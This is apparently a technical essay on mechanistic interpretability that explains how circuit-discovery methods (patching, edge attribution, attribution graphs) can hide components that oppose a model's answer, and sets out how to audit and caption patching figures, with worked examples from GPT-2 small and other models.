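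In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) give a fuller reason for using absolute values. They note that choosing the highest signed scores would produce a circuit that performs better but leaves out components that matter because of their negative effect. They wanted circuits that behave like the model, so they needed components with negative effects as well as positive ones.

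EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) improves edge scores by averaging gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. A gradient measured at one point can be zero even if the whole change from clean to corrupted has a large effect. Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence, whose gradient is always zero in the clean run. But KL scores do not show which answer an edge favours.

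The sign of a gradient score can also be wrong. On a task in a small model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of real patches. *Attribution Patching* recommends using the approximation to find candidates and then patching them. A signed ranking that drops D misses an important component, which *Attribution Patching* argues is much worse for this purpose than including an unimportant one.

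### Current selection rules

The MIB benchmark ranks by signed scores for CPR and by absolute scores for CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD when it compares a newer way of calculating gradients with EAP and EAP-IG. CMD does not test whether a method gets the signs right, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* points out. Reversing the sign of every score would not change the chosen circuits or the CMD.

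Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that ranking edges by absolute value can select so many opposing edges that the circuit no longer behaves like the model. They tried filling a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that have the highest positive scores, and the rest with the remaining edges that score highest by absolute value, whatever their sign. This rule alone improved CMD on three of six combinations of task and model and worsened it on the other three. The biggest gain was on IOI in GPT-2 small, where CMD fell from 0.041 to 0.022. The best share varied between tasks and models, so it has to be tuned each time.

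Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the signs were stable. When they scored ten samples of the training data separately, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. Removing edges whose confidence intervals did not clearly exclude zero raised CPR on all six combinations but made CMD worse on four. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285, so the removed edges seem to include some that the model's behaviour depends on. They calculated the intervals by resampling the data ten times and dividing the spread of the resulting averages by the square root of ten. That spread already measures the uncertainty, so the intervals are about a third of the proper width and the filter is less strict than it looks.

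In the competition, a version that combined these ideas did very well on some tasks and badly on others. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that its CMD was 0.01 on IOI in Qwen-2.5 but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where ordinary EAP scored 0.09. The evidence supports keeping the sign when choosing edges, but not any particular mixture of positive and negative edges.

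Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits had different edges but worked about equally well on all the words. Even repeated runs on words of similar frequency gave different circuits, so an edge's absence from one diagram is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

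Makou and colleagues also found that the score beside a diagram may describe a larger network than the one drawn. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each component that has at least one selected edge. The extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, and some of them could connect to opposing components that the diagram does not show.

### Attribution graphs

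In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how a model produces one word of its response to one prompt. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a network of features, units that each tend to respond to a recognizable concept. Of the millions of features, only about a hundred are active at each token. They also held the attention patterns and normalization fixed, so that a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges.

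An edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, and it is negative if the source inhibits the target. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. They measure the loss with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of important inputs that the graph accounts for. For one prompt, their default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while the mildest setting left 236 nodes and 0.87. The score does not distinguish missing inputs that supported the output from those that opposed it.

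Later papers prune in similar ways:

- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) selects features by their share of the total absolute influence.
- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) keeps the features that cover 80% of the contribution to the output and the edges that cover 95% of the total edge effect.
- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes edges whose absolute weight is below a cut-off.

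A cut-off on absolute weight keeps a strong negative edge, as does a ranking by absolute influence. Neither keeps thirty weak ones.

#### Features that inhibition has switched off

Attribution graphs lose inhibition through pruning, and also because they include only active features. If one feature suppresses another completely, neither the suppressed feature nor the inhibitory edge to it appears in the graph.

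Ameisen and colleagues describe features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent being unable to answer a question. Features for familiar people and things suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the standard graph omits them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active for at least one of the two.

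This works when researchers can think of a suitable comparison. When they can't, Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features one at a time and looking for inactive ones that become active. They also considered averaging connections over many prompts, but their method gives more weight to features that are active together, so it misses a feature that consistently prevents another from activating.

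The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* also calculates effects only for features with nonzero activations, so it has the same limitation. Drawing negative edges in a different colour helps only when the inhibited feature is still partly active.

### Is a small diagram worth the loss?

Researchers prune heavily because nobody can read a diagram with tens of thousands of edges. GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges between its components, and an attribution graph can still have tens of thousands after pruning. Ameisen and colleagues need an interactive viewer even for their pruned graphs, and they group similar features by hand to make the simple diagrams in their paper.

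This justifies leaving out most components, but not hiding the sign of those that remain, since a minus sign or a second colour takes up almost no space. It also doesn't justify omitting the total effect of the components left out, which fits in one line of the caption.

The choice is harder when an opposing component would take the place of a supporting one. If a diagram has room for only one more component after A and B, it can show either C, which supports the answer, or D, which opposes it. C belongs in a diagram of which parts of the model produce the answer, but D is more important if the diagram is meant to explain why the model isn't more confident. The caption should state the diagram's purpose, because either version would mislead a reader who expected the other.

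### Keeping the sign in a small diagram

The simplest method is to colour positive and negative edges differently and show their size by thickness. The legend must explain what the sign refers to, because in EAP it is the edge's estimated effect on the final output, while in an attribution graph it is the effect on the next feature. A negative edge into a "can't answer" feature therefore helps the model to answer. Colouring the boxes by whether each feature supports or opposes the output overall makes this easier to see.

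Grouping features in a diagram can also hide effects of opposite sign. Ameisen and colleagues generally try to group features whose effects on later features have the same sign. If a researcher merged A and D into one box, the box's effect would be 0.40, the same as B's, and the diagram would no longer show the strongest disagreement in the network.

Researchers can rank supporting and opposing components in separate lists, so that C and D are not ranked against each other. Gao and Gao similarly group readers and brakes separately. For the invented network, the two lists would be "Supporting: A 0.70, B 0.40, C 0.20" and "Opposing: D −0.30".

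The caption should also give the summed effect of everything the researcher pruned. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image-generating diffusion models, does part of this. It reports that pruning about 90% of the edges raises the average error in the sum of attributions by about 4 percentage points. Separate totals for supporting and opposing effects would also show what kind of influence the pruning removed. For the network with thirty small components, the caption could read: "Not shown: 31 components. Supporting effects total 0; opposing effects total −0.30."

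In a real model, noise makes the totals of positive and negative effects both larger, because random positive errors add to one and random negative errors to the other. The separate effects may also not sum to the combined effect if later components compensate for an ablation. Researchers can avoid both problems by ablating all the pruned components together and reporting the change in logit difference. If the logit difference rises, the components missing from the diagram oppose the answer on balance.

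## Checking whether a figure hides evidence against its mechanism

A reader can audit a published patching figure in six steps. Only the last one requires running the model.

1. State the claim in one sentence, including whether it covers one component or a whole mechanism.
2. Write down which signed result would contradict the claim.
3. Find the metric's range, the normalization, any cap and the colour limits.
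4. Recover the raw values from code or tables.
5. Count the values below 0 and above 1, and compare their size with the effects the claim relies on.
6. Rerun the experiment with the patching direction reversed, then with several components ablated together.

The second step comes before the raw values because someone who has already seen them can make almost any claim fit.

### Matching the claim to the counter-evidence

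The same negative value can contradict one claim and leave another untouched.

| Claim | Contradicted by | Not contradicted by |
|---|---|---|
| This component matters | An effect that vanishes on new prompts, or that an unrelated activation also produces | Opposition from other components |
| These components are the whole mechanism | A reliable effect of either sign from a component outside the set | Opposition from a component inside the set |
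| This component is not involved | An effect that appears once another component is ablated, or effects that cancel across prompts | A tiny effect no larger than that of a random control |
| This component carries a particular piece of information | An equal effect from an activation without that information | Larger effects from other components |

Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small helps to produce "Mary" however strongly head 10.7 opposes it, so the claim that 9.9 matters still holds. But the Name Movers can't be the whole mechanism, because the model's actual preference also depends on the heads that oppose "Mary".

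The wording of a claim can also hide a negative effect that the figure shows. Munigety (2026, *From Correlation to Cause*) patched single heads in GPT-2 small on IOI and found strong negative recovery for head 10.7, but called it a "backup head". A reader who saw only the text would confuse it with the Backup Name Movers, which support the answer.

In the same experiment, head 9.9 alone scored 1.02, but it isn't the whole mechanism. Wang and colleagues found that the backups preserve most of the behaviour without any of the Name Movers.

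Positive effects can also be evidence against a mechanism. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a head in Qwen2.5-7B that matters for adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring its activation at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage from an ablation. Moving the activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control activation, from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, raised it by 1.338. Because the control had the larger effect, the experiment gives no evidence that the head carries the instruction to add.

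### Reading the scale and the raw values

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read bar charts, is a good example of what to look for in the third step. It gives the formula for its normalized effect, says that the scores are not clipped, and reports that no sample has a gap below 0.000001 between the two unpatched runs. That limit prevents division by zero, but small gaps can still inflate the ratios, so an auditor would want the distribution of the gaps.

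Averaging can also hide negative effects. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) shows heads with negative recovery in blue, so the sign is visible, but the scores are averages over several datasets. The authors checked that the same heads have high recovery on each dataset, so averaging doesn't undermine the claim about the strongest positive heads. In other heads, positive and negative effects could still cancel.

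An auditor needs a control to judge whether a negative value is large. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls: patching the same heads from a prompt with the same rule but different words, and patching an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. An effect counts only if it is larger than the effects of both controls. An auditor can apply the same standard to negative effects.

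Readers need the spread of the control scores, as well as their average, to judge how negative a result must be to stand out. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports a mean recovery of −0.0032 over 32 maths problems when patching with random activations. This shows that the control has no consistent effect, but not how far individual control scores fall below zero.

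### Reversing the patch and ablating together

Reversing the direction of patching tests whether a zero effect comes from the design of the experiment. Noising alone can miss duplicated components. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), searches that combined noising with denoising found more complete circuits at the same number of edges. These circuits also varied less across 30 random seeds.

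Reversal does not find every duplicate. A dormant backup appears only when the experimenter also ablates the component it replaces.

An opposing component, like D in the invented network, should have the same sign in noising and denoising if the noising scale counts damage as positive. If a real component's sign changes, its effect depends on the state of the rest of the network, and any claim about that effect should include the state in which it was tested.

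### The completeness test

Wang and colleagues devised a more systematic joint ablation, the completeness test. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and answers correctly if either one works. One circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, although it is only half of the mechanism. To detect the missing half, an experimenter removes that circuit from both the proposed explanation and the full model. The explanation then has no components left, but the model still answers correctly using the other circuit.

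For a proposed circuit C, a full model M and any subset K of the circuit's components, the score is

**incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|**

where F is the average logit difference. Everything outside C is ablated in the first term, and only K is ablated in the second. The score should be small for every choice of K.

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. They removed random sets of heads, then whole classes such as the Name Movers, and every score was small. They also ran a greedy search, which added heads to the removed set K one at a time to make the score large, and found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. One of these sets combined two Name Movers with three heads from much earlier in the circuit. Because the sets mixed different kinds of head, the researchers could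 not tell what the circuit was missing.

"Interpretability in the Wild" compared its circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative heads. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's 0.46. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes of them, from both the model and the simpler circuit showed that this circuit was incomplete, because the model then did much better than the circuit. A greedy search for heads to remove found similarly large gaps between model and circuit for both circuits, so it did not show that the larger one was better.

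#### What the test can miss

A circuit can pass a test on the subsets of heads that a researcher happens to try but fail on others. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) removes only whole classes of heads, and the IOI circuit passed that version of the test before a greedy search found its weaknesses.

A high score also has several possible causes. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), which applies the test to a Llama-7B circuit, mentions both missing heads and backup heads. The absolute value in the formula hides whether the circuit scores above or below the model. A circuit that scores above the model is probably missing components that lower performance, and one that scores below is probably missing components that raise it. Wang and colleagues plotted the circuit's score against the model's, which shows the direction of the difference.

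The test can also miss omitted components whose effects cancel. In the modified invented network, A, B, C and D have effects of 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 and −0.40. A circuit of A and C has a logit difference of 3, the same as the model. Removing A lowers both logit differences to −0.2, and every other choice of K also gives equal scores. The circuit therefore passes the test although it omits B, the second-largest supporter, and D, the only opponent. To find them, an experimenter has to ablate components outside the circuit too. For example, ablating D alone raises the model's logit difference from 3 to 4.6.

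### An audit of a published result

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared two versions of GPT-2 small. Both continued training from the same weights on the same billion tokens. One, the robust model, also trained on inputs that an attack had altered to increase its errors. Elimadi used EAP-IG to score each model's 32,491 edges on 200 IOI prompts, then built circuits of 16 different sizes by keeping the edges with the largest absolute scores.

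The claim is that the robust model needs a smaller circuit than the standard model when the required faithfulness is high. The robust model first reaches 90% faithfulness with 1,000 edges and 95% with 2,000, while the standard model needs 4,000 and 16,000.

If the robust model's faithfulness fell back below the target as more edges were added, that would contradict the proposed mechanism. It would mean the model's small circuit had reached the target partly by leaving out edges that oppose the answer.

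The metric is the logit difference, normalized in the usual way. The scores go as low as −1.08, so they are not capped at 0. The figure is a line plot and has no colour scale.

**The raw values.** Elimadi prints them in an appendix. These are ten of the 16 sizes:

| Edges kept | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.97 | −0.23 | −1.08 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
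| Robust | −0.98 | −0.49 | −0.89 | −0.09 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Of the 32 IOI scores, none is above 1 and 15 are below 0, all for circuits of 128 edges or fewer. Elimadi points out the negative scores and suggests that ranking edges by absolute score adds opposing edges to the circuit early. These scores do not contradict the claim, which concerns much larger circuits.

The robust model's drop from 0.97 to 0.92 matters more. The 2,000 edges added in that step lower the score on balance. If a circuit has to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, the robust model needs 8,000 edges and the standard model still needs 16,000, so the advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold. With a 90% threshold, it remains fourfold.

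A circuit with no edges should score 0 by definition, but circuits with one, two and four edges all score −0.97 in the standard model and −0.98 in the robust one. A single strong opposing edge could cause this, but so could setting the zero point incorrectly. Swapping the names roughly reverses the logit difference, so if the calculation set 0 at no preference between the names instead of at the corrupted run, a circuit that did nothing would score about −1.

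If the zero were moved to the one-edge score, both models would first reach 90% at 1,000 edges, but they would differ at 95%. The robust model would reach 95% at 1,000 edges and stay above it, while the standard model would need 4,000 or 8,000. A reader can't tell which explanation is right from the printed values, but could from the code.

An outside reader needs the code and trained models to do the reruns, and Elimadi has promised to release them. Elimadi ran a joint ablation to look for backups, but on circuits of only 10 to 14 components. Those circuits had faithfulness far below 85%, so the test is not evidence for or against the claim.

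The printed table includes both the negative values and the later drop, so nothing was hidden in this case and the audit is possible. The evidence favours a smaller circuit for the robust model at 95%, but the size of the advantage depends on counting the first crossing. First crossings were in the same direction for three other robust models and a pair trained on different text. Elimadi used one fixed set of prompts without resampling, so it is unclear whether the drop of 0.05 is larger than sampling noise.

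### How stable patching results are

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small varies between prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the effect of such an edge has the opposite sign from its mean on about 2% of prompts. With EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the share would be above 16%.

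An average over many prompts can still be reliable when the effect varies between them. Over 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Averages are doubtful when the effect is small or close to a selection threshold.

Choosing a circuit magnifies these small differences. Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.56 over three models and three tasks, a score at which two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Rephrasing the prompts gave a higher average, 0.80.

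Changing the settings had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the overlap with the most typical circuit fell to 0.07 on IOI and 0.09 on another task. The IOI result is weak evidence about good circuits, because the circuits found there had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a stronger effect of wording. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no edges with the circuits for the other. In one case, a circuit chosen to favour plural verbs on one sentence favoured singular verbs when patched into the model on another sentence. The sign of an effect can therefore change with the sentence even when the task stays the same.

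Wu and colleagues also explain some extreme scores. For one sentence, a circuit of 31 edges missed the model's behaviour by 0.27 of the gap, but a larger circuit missed it by about 80 times the gap. Extreme scores like this came mostly from sentences where the gap was close to zero, and the unnormalized errors on those sentences tended to be smaller than average.

A mechanism can be stable even when the edges in its circuit are not. Makou and colleagues found that the edges shared by most of their circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a similar pattern for circuits used to change a model's behaviour. Circuits found from two samples of examples had overlaps of 0.58 to 0.77, but the resulting changes to the activations pointed in nearly the same direction.

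Researchers can also select only stable components. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the circuit search in image classifiers on many altered datasets and keeps a component only if it appears often enough. Circuits from 40 random seeds had an average overlap of 0.97. The rule makes the circuit reproducible, but it could discard many weak opposing components whose combined effect matters.

In an audit, one weak negative edge is therefore poor evidence against a mechanism. The evidence is much better if a group of components lowers the answer's score on new prompts, with new templates and under another corruption. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. That threshold covers only which edges are in the circuit, so researchers should also report how often each important effect changes sign.

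### What a figure and its caption should state

Most of the necessary information fits in a few sentences. The notes to the heatmaps in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which show concept scores rather than patching effects, explain what red and blue mean, fix the neutral colour at zero and use the same limits for every example of a concept. They also state that the smoothing is only for display. A patching figure and its caption should state:

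- whether the claim covers some supporting components or the whole mechanism
- the model, the number of prompts and templates, and the corruption
- the direction of patching, and what a negative value means
- what each cell or edge includes, such as one head or a window of ten layers
- the metric, with the average clean and corrupted values in raw units
- how the researchers normalized and averaged, and how many prompts they excluded
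- any cap, and how many values lay beyond it
- the colour limits and the value of the neutral colour
- the lowest and highest values, and how many fell below 0 or above 1
- the uncertainty across prompts, and the spread of a random control
- the joint effect of everything the figure leaves out
- whether anyone tested the reverse direction and a joint ablation
- where to find the raw values and the code
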